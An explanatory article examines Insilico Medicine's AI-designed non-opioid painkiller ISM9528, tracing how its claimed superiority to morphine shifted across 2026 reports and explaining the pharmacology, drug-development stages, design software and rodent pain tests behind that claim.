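# The AI-designed painkiller from Abu Dhabi and the claim that it beats morphine

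## The announcement and the terms needed to judge it

On 16 October 2026 The National, an Abu Dhabi newspaper, reported that scientists in the emirate had used artificial intelligence (AI) to develop a painkiller "more effective than morphine". *Abu Dhabi scientists use AI to develop pain killer* (Al Nowais, 2026) also reported that the president of Insilico Medicine, the company behind the painkiller, said the drug had shown "unprecedented" results in initial tests.

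The drug is ISM9528, an experimental pill. It does not belong to the opioids, the class of drugs that includes morphine, codeine and fentanyl. Most drugs work by acting on a particular molecule in the body, usually a protein, called the target. Insilico has kept ISM9528's target secret and refers to it only as Target Z.

The first reported human dose was given in late October, after the article appeared. The president's "initial tests" must therefore have been done in the laboratory and in animals, and the comparison with morphine must have been made in animals. Most readers of the headline will have understood it to mean that the drug relieves patients' pain better than morphine does, but a drug can outperform morphine in animal tests without doing so in patients.

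### Insilico and its backers in Abu Dhabi

Insilico uses AI to search for drug targets and design molecules that act on them. Its Abu Dhabi centre is in Masdar City, a planned business district, and has 40 specialists, according to Insilico Medicine's April 2026 release, *Generative AI leap*. The release announced the centre's first drug candidate, a molecule against a brain cancer, and ISM9528 was the second.

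The Abu Dhabi Investment Office, the government body that courts foreign companies, has supported the centre since January 2023. The emirate's Department of Health and the Emirates Drug Establishment, the federal drug regulator, have also publicly backed it. The regulator began what Insilico calls a strategic partnership with the company in 2026. Both authorities later approved the first human study of ISM9528, according to *The CEO Swallowed His Own AI-Designed Painkiller* (2026), an article on the technology site Nexithon Technologies. Nothing suggests that the approval was improper, but a regulator in partnership with a company is not fully independent of it, so the approval is probably a slightly weaker outside check than it would otherwise be.

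Abu Dhabi has its own reasons to want a success. Semafor's *Abu Dhabi lab advances AI search for non-opioid painkillers* (2026) reported in July that the emirate is spending billions of dollars to attract biotechnology firms and had no drug discoveries before Insilico arrived. Each place with a share in the drug tends to claim credit for it, and the phrase "Abu Dhabi scientists" leaves out the others. According to the same article, Insilico shared the research with its Hong Kong staff, might run trials in Australia, and would probably have the finished drug made in China or India. The parent company is registered in the Cayman Islands and has further sites in Boston, Montreal and Shanghai. UAE Preferred's *Insilico Medicine Develops Second AI-Backed Pharmaceutical in UAE*, a page that promotes business between the Emirates and the United States, describes the firm as Boston-based.

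Insilico's shares have traded in Hong Kong since 30 December 2025. Its business is licensing drugs to larger companies, as in a March 2026 deal with Eli Lilly worth up to $2.75 billion. A favourable comparison with morphine is therefore worth money to the company long before any patient takes the pill.

### From July to December

In July 2026 Insilico nominated ISM9528 as a preclinical candidate, meaning that it had chosen this molecule from those it had made to prepare for human trials. It was the company's 31st such nomination since 2021. Alex Zhavoronkov, the founder and chief executive, told Semafor that the drug could do for pain what GLP-1 drugs, the recent class of weight-loss medicines, had done for obesity. Human trials were then due by 2027. Foster, in *Can AI uncover a new path to non-opioid pain relief?*, gave the same target year and reported that the company was still assembling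 the toxicology and manufacturing data that regulators require.

The National's report followed on 16 October. Days later, Abu Dhabi held its Future Health Summit. *‘No Evidence’ It Will Make You Live Longer* (Hossain, 2026) describes how the emirate courted AI drug developers, makers of wearable devices and longevity doctors there.

In late October, well ahead of the 2027 schedule, a first volunteer took the drug at a clinic in Abu Dhabi. The public learned of it on 17 November from a Chinese-language notice to the Hong Kong stock exchange, Insilico Medicine's *英矽智能完成AI驱动的非鸦片类止痛候选药物ISM9528探索性试验首例人体给药* (2026). The notice, issued under Zhavoronkov's name as chairman of the board, described an exploratory trial in healthy adults and did not identify the volunteer. On 3 December, a Chinese-language press release, Insilico Medicine's *英矽智能完成ISM9528首次人体临床给药， 创始人兼CEO作为健康受试者参与该探索性研究* (2026), disclosed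 that the volunteer was Zhavoronkov.

### What the claim said each time

The comparison with morphine kept changing over these five months. The July version appeared in *Insilico Medicine nominates ISM9528 non-opioid chronic pain candidate using AI*, an article in the trade magazine Drug Target Review. The table lists it alongside the later versions.

| Date (2026) | Where | Wording | Compared with | In whom |
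|---|---|---|---|---|
| July | Drug Target Review | efficacy exceeding morphine "in some preclinical models" | morphine | animals, in some tests |
| 16 October | Al Nowais | "more effective than morphine" | morphine | headline does not specify |
| 6 November | Hossain | "beat morphine in animal tests" | morphine | animals |
| 17 November | Insilico Medicine | better than standard treatment in models of post-surgical and nerve pain (translated) | an unnamed standard treatment | animals |
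| December | Zhavoronkov to Semafor, as Nexithon Technologies relayed it | nearly as powerful as a morphine injection (paraphrase) | injected morphine | not specified |

The July wording is the most careful of those that mention morphine. A preclinical model is an animal in which researchers produce something resembling a human condition, for instance by tying off a nerve, and then measure how the animal behaves. "In some" limits the claim further, since morphine may have done as well or better in other models, or nobody may have made the comparison there. Carol Satler, Insilico's senior vice president for clinical development outside cancer, gave Foster a still narrower account. The result against morphine that she described came from one type of test, in a group of animals so small that she would not put a percentage on the difference.

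By October the headline no longer included the two limits, "some" and the mention of animals. The quotation marks around "more effective than morphine" show that the newspaper was quoting someone, but not that the claim was about animals. Three weeks later, Hossain did mention animals but left out "some".

In its notice of 17 November, Insilico Medicine claimed that ISM9528 outperformed standard treatment in animal models of acute pain after surgery and of neuropathic pain, which is pain from damage to or disease of the nerves. The notice did not mention morphine, and in it the company warned investors against relying on it unduly. The standard treatment was probably different for each kind of pain. Morphine is a usual treatment for severe pain after an operation, but for neuropathic pain doctors generally turn first to other medicines, among them certain antidepressants and drugs originally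 developed for epilepsy. Outperforming the standard treatment for neuropathic pain therefore need not mean outperforming morphine. Insilico's emphasis has also varied. The headline in Drug Target Review presented ISM9528 as a candidate for chronic pain, while Foster reported that acute pain was the company's main goal.

The December version is weaker than the earlier ones in that it describes the drug as nearly as good as morphine rather than better. But it seems to extend the claim to people, because Zhavoronkov had taken the drug by then and the comparison is with "a morphine injection". It also adds that the drug has neither morphine's side effects nor its risk of addiction. Nexithon Technologies noted that no result on pain relief in humans had appeared, and that Semafor itself had reported that the pain tests in the study do not count as evidence that the drug works.

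The October and December versions could both be true if they refer to different doses of morphine or different ways of giving it. To see how, the reader needs to know what morphine does and what "effective" and "powerful" can mean.

### How morphine relieves pain, and what else it does

Morphine comes from the opium poppy, and researchers still compare other strong painkillers with it. It imitates endorphins, molecules that the body makes to reduce pain. Both bind to the mu-opioid receptor, a protein on the surface of many nerve cells along the pain pathway.

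When someone breaks an ankle, nerve fibres from the ankle release chemical signals onto a second set of nerve cells in the spinal cord, which pass the message up to the brain. Morphine occupies receptors on both the fibres and the second set of cells. This closes calcium channels in the fibres, so they release less of their signal, and opens potassium channels in the second cells, making them harder to excite. As a result, less of the message reaches the brain. Morphine also acts in the brainstem, where it frees a group of nerve cells to send inhibiting signals back down to the spinal cord. Higher in the brain, it changes how much the remaining pain matters to patients, who often report that they can still feel it but mind it less.

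Opioids cause side effects because mu-opioid receptors are also found in places that have little to do with pain. Activating those in the brainstem slows breathing, which is how an opioid overdose kills. In the gut, it slows the muscles that move food along, causing constipation. In the brain's reward circuitry, it quietens cells that normally hold back the release of dopamine, a chemical messenger involved in wanting and learning. Dopamine then rises, and the person learns to want the drug again.

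Repeated use of morphine can also cause tolerance, physical dependence and addiction, which people often confuse. Tolerance means the body has adapted to the drug, so the same dose relieves less pain. Physical dependence means that stopping suddenly causes withdrawal, with sweating, cramps and agitation. Addiction is compulsive use despite harm. A patient can become tolerant and dependent after weeks of properly supervised treatment without being addicted, but all three problems make it harder to keep someone on morphine for long.

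Morphine relieves pain and causes most of its harm through the same receptor, the mu-opioid receptor, so lowering the dose reduces both. A non-opioid painkiller with a different target is appealing because, if it does not act on the mu-opioid receptor, it should not stop a patient's breathing in the way morphine does. One can infer this advantage from the mechanism before any trial.

But the inference doesn't support the claims "no side effects" or "not addictive". Benzodiazepines, sedatives such as Valium, don't work through opioid receptors, but they still cause dependence and addiction. ISM9528 enters the brain, as its makers intend, and its effects on alertness, mood or craving depend on its target, which outsiders don't know. The December claim needs separate evidence on these points, from people who have taken the drug for longer than a few days.

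### Efficacy and potency

Pharmacologists distinguish between a drug's efficacy and its potency. Efficacy is the largest effect the drug can produce, which for a painkiller means how much pain it can relieve. A drug is more potent if a smaller dose produces the same effect. Everyday words such as "strong" and "powerful" cover both, but one drug can be more potent than another and still have lower efficacy.

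A simple formula describes how many drugs behave as the dose rises:

relief = maximum relief × dose ÷ (dose + half-maximum dose)

Efficacy is the maximum relief a drug can give. The half-maximum dose, which gives half of that relief, measures potency. The smaller this dose is, the more potent the drug. In a hypothetical example, drug A can remove at most 80% of a patient's pain and needs 10 mg to remove 40%. Drug B can remove at most 40% and needs 1 mg to remove 20%. B is therefore ten times as potent as A but has half the efficacy.

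| Dose of each | Relief from drug A | Relief from drug B |
|---|---|---|
| 1 mg | 7% | 20% |
| 8 mg | 36% | 36% |
| 100 mg | 73% | 40% |

At 1 mg, B relieves almost three times as much pain as A. At 8 mg the two drugs relieve the same amount, and at 100 mg A relieves far more. All three results are correct, but only the comparison at 100 mg, where both curves have nearly flattened out, shows which drug has the greater efficacy. A test that compares one dose of a new drug with one dose of morphine can therefore favour the new drug simply because the morphine dose was low.

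Fentanyl, for example, is roughly a hundred times as potent as morphine, so doctors measure it in micrograms, but it doesn't give patients a hundred times the pain relief.

Patients rarely get the maximum effect of an opioid, because sedation and slowed breathing limit the dose first. Suppose that drug A became dangerous above 8 mg. Patients could not use its advantage at 100 mg, and would do equally well on drug B. A drug's practical value depends on the relief it gives at doses people can tolerate. A non-opioid with less efficacy than morphine in the strict sense could still be the better medicine, if patients could safely take enough of it.

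"More effective than morphine" is a claim about efficacy, and so is the July wording. To support it, even in animals, Insilico would have to show results at several doses of each drug, or at least at a dose of morphine that gives close to its maximum pain relief. "Nearly as powerful as a morphine injection" is not clearly about either efficacy or potency. It may mean that a capsule of ISM9528 gives about as much relief as one ordinary injection, for which 10 mg is the conventional reference dose. The comparison with an injection matters because the same dose of morphine has much less effect when swallowed. The liver breaks down much of it before it can circulate, and only about a third reaches the bloodstream.

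The two versions could both be true if ISM9528 beats a modest dose of morphine in an animal but falls a little short of a full injection in a person. The simpler explanation is that the December version was worded loosely in an interview. Neither version includes doses, so there is no way to tell which explanation is right.

### The stages a drug passes through

Drug developers start by looking for a target and a molecule that acts on it. Insilico says this work, up to the nomination of a preclinical candidate, takes it 12 to 18 months on average, compared with an industry average of 4.5 years. It says it makes and tests 60 to 200 molecules per programme. A preclinical candidate is a molecule that has shown some effect in cells and animals and has passed early safety screens. It still needs formal toxicology studies, in which researchers give animals large and repeated doses to find out what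 the drug damages. The company also has to show that it can manufacture the drug to a consistent standard. The company then applies to a regulator for permission to test the drug in people.

Phase 1 trials test how much of a drug people can safely take, usually in healthy volunteers. They also measure the drug's pharmacokinetics, or how the body absorbs, distributes, breaks down and removes it over time. The Phase 1 trial of another Insilico drug, ISM8969, is a typical size. Insilico Medicine's *英矽智能完成AI驱动的NLRP3抑制剂ISM8969 I期临床试验首例人体给药，达成与衡泰生物合作的首个临床里程碑* (2026) announced the trial in June. It is in Australia and has places for 80 healthy volunteers and 20 obese adults at risk of heart disease. Volunteers are randomly assigned to the drug or a placebo, a dummy treatment that looks the same, and neither they nor the staff know which they are getting. Some volunteers take one dose and others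 take several, and the dose rises from group to group.

Phase 2 trials test the drug in patients and look for the first signs of benefit. Companies often split this phase into a small Phase 2a, to see whether the drug does anything useful, and a larger Phase 2b, to settle the dose. Phase 3 trials are larger still, and regulators rely on them when deciding whether to approve the drug. Foster reported that rentosertib, Insilico's drug for a scarring disease of the lungs, has completed Phase 2a and is now in a Phase 3 trial that is to follow 320 patients for 52 weeks.

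Painkiller trials need a placebo group because pain often fades on its own and people who expect relief tend to feel some. But a trial with only a placebo for comparison can show only that a drug is better than a placebo. To find out whether it is better than morphine, researchers need an active comparator, an established drug that they give to another group in the same trial. Showing that ISM9528 is "more effective than morphine" in patients would take a trial that randomly assigned people in pain to one drug or the other, at doses that made the comparison fair to morphine. Such trials normally take place in Phases 2 and 3.

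Most drug candidates fail at some point in this process. According to Insilico Medicine, the company nominated 30 preclinical candidates between 2021 and April 2026. By then, it says, regulators had cleared 12 for human trials, three had reached Phase 2, and one had completed a Phase 2a trial. Many of the candidates are recent and still in development, so these numbers don't give a failure rate, but they do show that a nominated candidate is still far from being a medicine.

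ISM9528 is near the start of human testing. Nexithon Technologies lists the drug's single-volunteer study as "Early Phase 1", a label for small exploratory studies that come before the usual Phase 1 trial. Insilico Medicine said in its November notice that it might file further documents with the authorities and, if they agreed, enlarge the study.

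## How software chose the target and designed the molecule

Insilico Medicine used two of its own programs to arrive at ISM9528. PandaOmics ranks molecules in the body as possible drug targets, and Chemistry42 proposes new compounds to act on the target the company picks. Both are part of a commercial software package called Pharma.AI, and Insilico also credits them with rentosertib, its lung drug. The company has said more about the software in general than about how it was used for this painkiller.

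### Ranking possible targets

According to Foster, PandaOmics analysed "omics", text and other data and found a pain-related pattern that pointed to Target Z. Omics data are measurements of a whole class of molecules at once, such as the activity of every gene in a tissue sample.

A simple version of such an analysis starts with nerve tissue from people with and without chronic pain. Software compares the two groups' activity levels for each of the roughly 20,000 human genes that carry instructions for proteins. If a gene is much more active in the people with pain, its protein may help cause the pain, and a drug that blocks the protein might relieve it.

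This comparison produces many false leads. Even if no gene were related to pain, about 1,000 of the 20,000 would pass the usual 5% threshold by chance. Statistical corrections remove most of those, but they can't show whether a gene's activity causes pain or results from it. Nerve tissue is also scarce because surgeons rarely have a reason to remove it from living patients, so pain researchers rely heavily on tissue from dead donors and animals.

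Other kinds of evidence help narrow the list. Inherited genetic variants are useful because people have them before any pain begins, so the pain can't have caused them. Papers, patents and trial records may hold clues that nobody has put together. The software has to combine all this into one ranking, which depends on how much weight each kind of evidence gets. Suppose a little-studied protein scores 0.9 out of 1 on gene activity but only 0.1 on text, because hardly anyone has written about it. If the two count equally, its overall score is 0.5. If text makes up 80% of the score, it gets 0.26 and drops far down the list. A search for new targets therefore has to give text less weight, which lets in more false leads.

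Some of the scores in PandaOmics have little to do with disease. Insilico Medicine's *Annual Report 2025* lists four that the company added that year: confidence, commercial tractability, druggability and mechanism clarity. Druggability is how readily a drug can bind to a protein and change what it does. A protein can therefore rank high partly because it would be a convenient or profitable target. The four scores may have favoured Target Z, since Insilico was probably looking for the target at about the time it added them.

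According to the same report, TargetPro, a related target-finding model that Insilico launched in 2025, retrieved 71.6% of known clinical targets, two to three times as many as public platforms such as Open Targets. This is some evidence that the rankings aren't arbitrary. But a model does well on this test by picking targets that drug developers have already chosen, many of which led to drugs that failed, and Target Z is supposed to be one they missed. A better test would rank targets using only data from before a certain date, then count how many of the new ones later yielded drugs that worked in patients.

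Accounts differ on how new Target Z is. Drug Target Review called the mechanism "previously unrecognised", whereas Foster wrote that the target "had not previously been systematically linked to pain management". The word "systematically" allows for scattered earlier findings, and since PandaOmics drew partly on text, some of the clues may well have been in print already. Connecting such clues would still be a good use of the software.

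In its July announcement of the drug, *AI创新切入千亿市场*, Insilico Medicine said PandaOmics had "assisted" (translated) in the discovery of the mechanism. That word is probably right, because people decide which data to feed in and which of the top-ranked proteins to test in the laboratory. Foster's account does not include Target Z's place in the ranking or how many other proteins Insilico tried and dropped. Both matter, because if the company tested the top twenty and only one held up, the choice of target depended mostly on the laboratory tests.

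At best, then, PandaOmics can supply a plausible target. Whether acting on it relieves pain is a question for experiments.

### Designing a molecule

Chemistry42 contains more than 40 generative models, according to Insilico Medicine. These models learn from known molecules and produce new ones that obey the same chemical rules, somewhat as a language model produces new sentences. The software scores the molecules, and chemists can use the scores to steer later rounds of design.

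The annual report describes several of the tools behind the scoring. One marks places in the target's pocket where a drug should have a particular feature, such as an electric charge. Another estimates how tightly a molecule will bind. It does this by comparing two similar molecules, A and B. In a simulation, the program gradually turns A into B, once inside the target's pocket and once in water, and works out the energy each change takes. The difference between the two energies shows which molecule binds better:

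how many times more tightly B binds = e^(energy advantage of B ÷ 0.62)

The energy is in kilocalories per mole, and 0.62 is the value for body temperature. An advantage of 1.4 means B binds about ten times as tightly. Good calculations of this kind are typically off by around 1 kilocalorie per mole, which is a fivefold error in binding strength. They can weed out poor molecules, but chemists have to make and test the best few to choose among them.

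A drug needs to do more than bind tightly to its target, so Chemistry42 also predicts a molecule's pharmacokinetics and whether it is likely to be toxic. Another tool works backwards from the finished molecule to simpler ingredients to find a way of making it.

These are general features of the software. For ISM9528, Foster reported that Insilico used models meant to improve the drug's selectivity (acting on the target and little else), metabolism and pharmacokinetics. The resulting drug can cross the blood-brain barrier, the lining of the brain's blood vessels that keeps most drugs out.

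Insilico has given more detail about ISM0387, the brain cancer candidate that came out of the Abu Dhabi centre in April 2026. It blocks PRMT5, an enzyme that some tumours come to depend on after losing the MTAP gene. The team started from published crystal structures, which show atom by atom how earlier drugs sit in the enzyme, and used Chemistry42 to generate 90 compounds with new chemical frameworks.

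To get the drug into the brain, the team adjusted five properties: the molecule's size, its polar surface area, the number of hydrogen atoms it can share with water, its acidity and how readily it dissolves in fat. Small, fatty molecules with few polar parts pass most easily from the blood into the brain. But fatty molecules also tend to break down faster in the liver and stick to proteins other than the target, so designers have to compromise. The team then checked its predictions by measuring how well the compounds crossed a barrier in the laboratory and how much reached the brain compared with the blood. ISM9528 also had to reach the brain, and Insilico probably used a similar approach.

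Work like this can produce a usable molecule, meaning one that binds to its target, survives in the body and reaches the brain. The drug could still fail to relieve pain if its target turned out not to matter for pain.

### How much of the work people did

For ISM0387, Insilico assembled a local team of two computational chemists, one medicinal chemist and one biologist. They had to choose a target by the third quarter of 2025, find a first series of active molecules in under 30 days and refine them in under six months. They narrowed the 90 compounds to four leads that reached the brain well and resisted breakdown.

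It isn't clear that chemists made all 90 compounds. Insilico Medicine said AI generated them and the team then evaluated, among other things, how easy they would be to make, which a team would want to know before making them. The laboratory work included tests on several cancer cell lines, measurements in more than one animal species and a 20-day tumour study, so four people probably had help with much of it.

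Zhavoronkov told Semafor that a typical programme uses less than three weeks of computing power, and sometimes only a few days. Three weeks is about 6% of a year-long programme. Most of the remaining time presumably goes on making compounds, testing them and deciding what to try next. This weakens the argument that Insilico benefits from Abu Dhabi's relatively cheap computing, which Semafor reported it relied on, because a programme that needs so little computing can't gain much from a discount.

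The National's headline had scientists using AI to develop the painkiller, and as a description of who did what, that seems fair.

### One year against 4.5

Insilico told Semafor that it discovered and validated ISM9528 in about a year. UAE Preferred compared this with an industry average of 4.5 years but gave no source. In its release on ISM0387, Insilico gave the same average alongside figures it credited to "research in Nature", without naming a paper.

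The number probably comes from a model of drug development that Steven Paul and colleagues at Eli Lilly published in 2010 in *Nature Reviews Drug Discovery*, a sister journal of *Nature*. They allowed one year to find the first active molecules for a chosen target, a year and a half to turn those into leads, and two years to refine the leads, for a total of 4.5 years. If this is the source, the benchmark is 16 years old and describes how large companies worked before the current generation of AI.

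Insilico has not used a consistent figure for the traditional timeline. *Insilico’s Chemistry42 empowered efficient discovery of potent, oral CBLB inhibitor for immuno-oncology* (2025), a company release about a cancer drug, put it at 2.5 to 4 years. The company used 4.5 years for ISM0387 in April 2026, and also in a release on another candidate, ISM5059. In August, Insilico Medicine (2026) went back to 2.5 to 4 years when announcing the eye-disease candidate ISM9077. A one-year programme therefore saves between 1.5 and 3.5 years, depending on the figure used.

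The clocks also start and stop at different points.

| What is timed | Start | End | Time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Industry, in the 2010 model | target already chosen | refined molecule | 4.5 years |
| Insilico's average, 2021–2024 | "project initiation" | nomination | 12–18 months |
| ISM0387 | launch of the pilot programme, May 2025 | nomination, 23 April 2026 | just under 12 months |
| ISM9528 | start of "discovery" | nomination, apparently | about 1 year |

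The comparison disadvantages Insilico in one way, because the time for ISM0387 included choosing a target, which the 2010 model leaves out. Other differences favour the company. An average over nominated candidates omits any programme that Insilico abandoned, and the company itself decides when a molecule is ready for nomination. Setting ISM9528's single year against an industry average also compares one of Insilico's quicker programmes with a typical one elsewhere. Comparing averages is fairer. Insilico's midpoint of 15 months is 3.6 times as fast as 4.5 years, and 2.6 times as fast as the midpoint of its other baseline.

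ISM0387 confirms that Insilico can go from launch to nomination in under a year, but the team could work from published structures of earlier drugs, and the company had already nominated another PRMT5 blocker, ISM1745, in early 2025. A year for ISM9528 would be more impressive because Insilico presents its target as new to pain, but less so if the year began only after PandaOmics had pointed to Target Z. The word "discovered" doesn't make clear when it began.

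A second measure of efficiency is the number of molecules made. ISM0387's 90 compounds fall within Insilico Medicine's usual range of 60 to 200 per programme, and ISM9528's total may well too. The company contrasts its approach with the screening of thousands of molecules, but conventional screening uses robots to test existing compounds at little cost each, while making a new compound can take a chemist days or weeks. The fair comparison is with the number of new compounds that a conventional programme makes. That can also run into the thousands, so Insilico's saving may still be large.

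Insilico probably does reach a candidate two to four times as fast as usual, but that has no bearing on whether the candidate works. The speed may even make each nomination weaker evidence that a drug will work, because a company that can produce candidates quickly can nominate ones it is less sure of. Nexithon Technologies reported that Insilico nominated 11 candidates in the first ten months of 2026, a company record.

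### The secrecy over Target Z

If Insilico named the target, outsiders could check much about ISM9528 within days, starting with human genetics. Some people are born with a gene variant that weakens or disables a protein, and their health suggests what a drug that blocks that protein might do. People with a disabled copy of the gene PCSK9, for instance, have unusually low cholesterol and little heart disease, which encouraged companies to develop drugs that block its protein. Drugs with this kind of genetic support have been more than twice as likely to reach the market as drugs without it. A geneticist who knew what Target Z was could check whether people with variants that affect it feel less pain.

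The same people might reveal side effects, as might trials of other drugs that act on the target, if any company has tried one for another disease. Even without such trials, a pharmacologist could look up where else in the body the protein is active. A target that also helps control the heartbeat would raise different worries from one found only in nerves. Whether acting on Target Z makes the body release more endorphins would also matter, because a drug that did so could share some of an opioid's effects without being an opioid itself. A literature search would soon show how new the idea is.

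Secrecy about the molecule's structure has a further consequence. Without the structure, no independent laboratory can make ISM9528 and repeat the comparison with morphine.

Insilico has a strong commercial reason to keep Target Z secret. A company generally can't patent a natural protein just for discovering its role in pain. It can patent its own molecules, but rivals who learn the target can design different ones, and they might do so quickly. Starting from other companies' published work, a core team of four developed a new candidate, ISM0387, in less than a year. If Insilico disclosed Target Z, a competitor could use that information in the same way.

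The company's disclosure habits fit this explanation. It names PRMT5 and CBLB (the target of its cancer drug), which other drug developers already knew. It describes ISM9077 as potentially the first drug of its kind, and identifies that drug's target only as "Target Y". Even for CBLB, Insilico's paper in the *Journal of Medicinal Chemistry* dealt with molecules built on a different framework from the candidate the company had nominated.

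Insilico can license a drug without publicly disclosing its target, and Zhavoronkov told Semafor that the company would license ISM9528. In the March deal, Eli Lilly paid $115 million up front for rights to a set of early-stage drugs that remain undisclosed, Nexithon Technologies reported. Buyers normally see the target and the data under a confidentiality agreement, so experts outside Insilico may well examine Target Z before the public does. If a buyer then paid a large sum for ISM9528, that would be modest evidence in the drug's favour.

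Many companies withhold a new target this early, and doing so is not a sign that the science is weak. But Insilico has publicised a comparison with morphine while withholding the information others would need to check it.

The secrecy probably won't last. Patent offices generally publish applications 18 months after the first filing. If Insilico first filed for ISM9528 between late 2025 and its nomination in July 2026, the application should appear between the spring of 2027 and January 2028. A patent on the molecule has to disclose its structure, and pharmacologists can often work out the target from the structure even if the application doesn't name it.

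## Animal tests of ISM9528 against morphine

The claim that ISM9528 beats morphine comes from tests on rodents. Satler described a writhing test and a nerve injury test to Foster. Insilico Medicine's *Interim Results Announcement for the Six Months Ended June 30, 2026* (2026), published on 26 August, mentions tests of nerve pain and of pain after surgery. The nerve pain test is presumably the nerve injury test Satler described, which would make three tests.

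| Test | What researchers do | What they measure | Human pain it stands for | Reported result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Writhing | inject dilute acid into the abdomen | number of writhes in 30 minutes | short-lived pain from inflammation inside the body | morphine cut writhing by about half, ISM9528 by more |
| Spinal nerve ligation | tie off a nerve near the spine | how firm a touch makes the animal pull its paw away | neuropathic pain | sensitivity fell as the dose of ISM9528 rose |
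| Surgical pain | probably cut and stitch a hind paw | probably the same | pain after an operation | ISM9528 beat an unnamed standard treatment |

Insilico has named morphine as the comparison only for the writhing test.

### The writhing test

A researcher injects dilute acetic acid, the acid in vinegar, into the animal's abdomen. The acid inflames the abdominal lining, and within minutes the animal starts to tighten its belly, twist its body and stretch its hind legs. Each of these movements counts as one writhe. Other animals get a drug before the acid, and if they writhe less, the researcher infers that they are in less pain. The closest human equivalent is something like the pain of an inflamed appendix.

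Insilico's team counted writhes for 30 minutes. Untreated animals writhed most, and those on morphine writhed about half as much. Satler said ISM9528 "drastically reduced" the response, but she would not put a percentage on its advantage over morphine because the experiments were short and used few animals.

Morphine had little effect here, although a large enough dose almost stops rodents from writhing. If Insilico's animals still writhed half as much as untreated ones, their dose was probably modest, and a larger one would have worked better.

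The writhing test can show that a drug beats a particular dose of morphine, but it can hardly show that the drug has greater efficacy. A high dose of morphine would nearly stop the writhing, so even if ISM9528 stopped it completely, the difference would be small.

Weaker painkillers also reduce writhing in this test, including ibuprofen and pentazocine, an opioid with a lower maximum effect than morphine. Pentazocine is much less effective against a harsher stimulus, such as intense heat on the tail. A drug could therefore stop an animal writhing and still do little for someone with a broken leg.

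### How the choice of dose can decide the result

An example with invented numbers shows how a drug can relieve more pain than morphine at one dose and less at another. Untreated animals writhe 40 times in half an hour. Researchers test three doses of morphine and three of a new drug, measured in milligrams per kilogram of body weight (mg/kg).

| Invented example | Low dose | Middle dose | High dose |
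|---|---|---|---|
| Morphine | 1 mg/kg: 20 writhes | 3 mg/kg: 10 writhes | 10 mg/kg: 4 writhes |
| New drug | 5 mg/kg: 24 writhes | 15 mg/kg: 16 writhes | 45 mg/kg: 11 writhes |

Morphine at 3 mg/kg reduced writhing slightly more than the high dose of ISM9528, and at 10 mg/kg it reduced writhing far more. Tripling the dose of ISM9528 from 15 to 45 mg/kg prevented only five more writhes, so its effect is levelling off and a higher dose would not close the gap. The company could still truthfully report that its drug beat morphine if it compared its high dose, with 11 writhes, to the low dose of morphine, with 20.

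To find this out, the researchers need a dose-response curve for each drug. They have to keep raising the dose until the effect levels off or side effects make a higher dose pointless.

The way the team gave the drugs could matter as much as the dose. If the researchers gave both drugs by mouth to treat them alike, morphine would have had much less effect than the same dose injected. Timing could matter too. Foster reported that ISM9528 started working relatively quickly in animals and lasted longer than the drugs it was compared with. Rodents clear morphine fast, so if the team gave both drugs well before the acid, the morphine may have been wearing off during the count.

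Then there is chance. Some animals writhe much more than others, whatever drug they get. In the invented example, suppose that the counts within each group have a standard deviation of 10, meaning that they typically differ from the group's average by about that much. The margin of error on the difference between two groups of equal size is roughly:

margin = 2 × standard deviation × √(2 ÷ animals per group)

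The 2 at the front of the formula should be slightly larger for very small groups. With six animals per group, the margin is about 13 writhes, so the new drug's lead of nine writhes over low-dose morphine could reflect anything from a true lead of 22 to a true deficit of four. With 20 animals per group, the margin is about six, and the new drug is very probably ahead of low-dose morphine. Satler was right to avoid a percentage, because one from a small group would have looked much more exact than it was.

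### Nerve injury and surgery

In spinal nerve ligation, researchers anaesthetise the animal and tightly tie one or two of the nerves that serve a hind leg, close to the spine. They leave a neighbouring nerve intact so the paw can still feel. Over the next few days, the paw becomes so sensitive that the animal pulls it away from touches it ignored before. People with damaged nerves often have the same symptom. After shingles, for example, the brush of a shirt can hurt.

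To measure the sensitivity, the researchers press nylon filaments of different stiffness against the underside of the paw. Each filament bends at a known force, which lets them work out the force at which the animal withdraws its paw half the time. They can then calculate how much of the lost tolerance a drug restores:

recovery = (force with drug − force after injury) ÷ (force before injury − force after injury)

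If an animal tolerated 15 grams before the injury, 3 grams after it and 9 grams on the drug, it regained 6 of the 12 grams it had lost, a recovery of half.

Foster reported that ISM9528 reduced this sensitivity and that higher doses reduced it more. This is probably the best evidence so far that ISM9528 acts on pain, because a steady improvement from dose to dose is less likely to be due to chance than a single good result. Without the figures, nobody outside the company can tell whether the highest dose restored most of the animals' tolerance or only a little.

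Insilico Medicine had already claimed in its interim report that ISM9528 outperformed standard treatment for both nerve pain and surgical pain. The claim appears again in the November notice, but neither document names the treatment. For nerve pain, the obvious possibilities are the epilepsy drugs pregabalin and gabapentin. In the interim report, the company did name the comparison drug for ISM0900, a candidate drug for heart disease, which it said had outperformed muvalaplin in non-human primates.

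A published comparison with pregabalin shows how much the missing details can matter. In *Pharmacology and Mechanism of Action of HSK16149*, Gou, Yu and colleagues (2021) tested HSK16149, a drug from their own company, Haisco, that acts on the same target as pregabalin. It was 23 times as potent as pregabalin in the binding test, but only about three times as potent in two rat models of nerve pain, where 10 mg/kg worked about as well as 30 mg/kg of pregabalin. The rats got similar relief from either drug, so the advantage was a lower dose. If the paper had reported only that HSK16149 beat pregabalin at equal doses, readers could easily have concluded that it relieved more pain.

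Insilico has said less about its surgical test than about the other two. In the usual version, researchers anaesthetise a rat, make a cut about a centimetre long through the skin and muscle on the underside of a hind paw, and stitch the wound closed. They test the paw with the same nylon filaments over the following hours and days. The soreness fades as the wound heals, much as it does in patients.

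The standard treatment in this test may have been morphine, but it could also have been an anti-inflammatory drug such as ibuprofen. Morphine would fit the July wording in Drug Target Review that ISM9528 beat morphine in "some preclinical models", since Satler described only one test in which it did. If the drug was morphine, the claim would have better support than the writhing test gives it, because pain after surgery is one of the main reasons doctors prescribe morphine. Insilico could settle the question by naming the drug.

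### Sedation can look like pain relief

In all three tests, the researchers look for an animal that moves less or reacts later. An animal that is drowsy, weak or poorly coordinated also does both. Sedatives and muscle relaxants can reduce writhing without relieving any pain. In the nerve injury test, the effect rose steadily with the dose, but this does not rule out sedation, which also increases with dose.

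The problem is especially important for ISM9528 because the drug enters the brain, where sedatives act. Comparing it with morphine could make the problem worse, because morphine tends to make mice more active. If Insilico used mice, a drug that made them sleepy would have had an unfair advantage.

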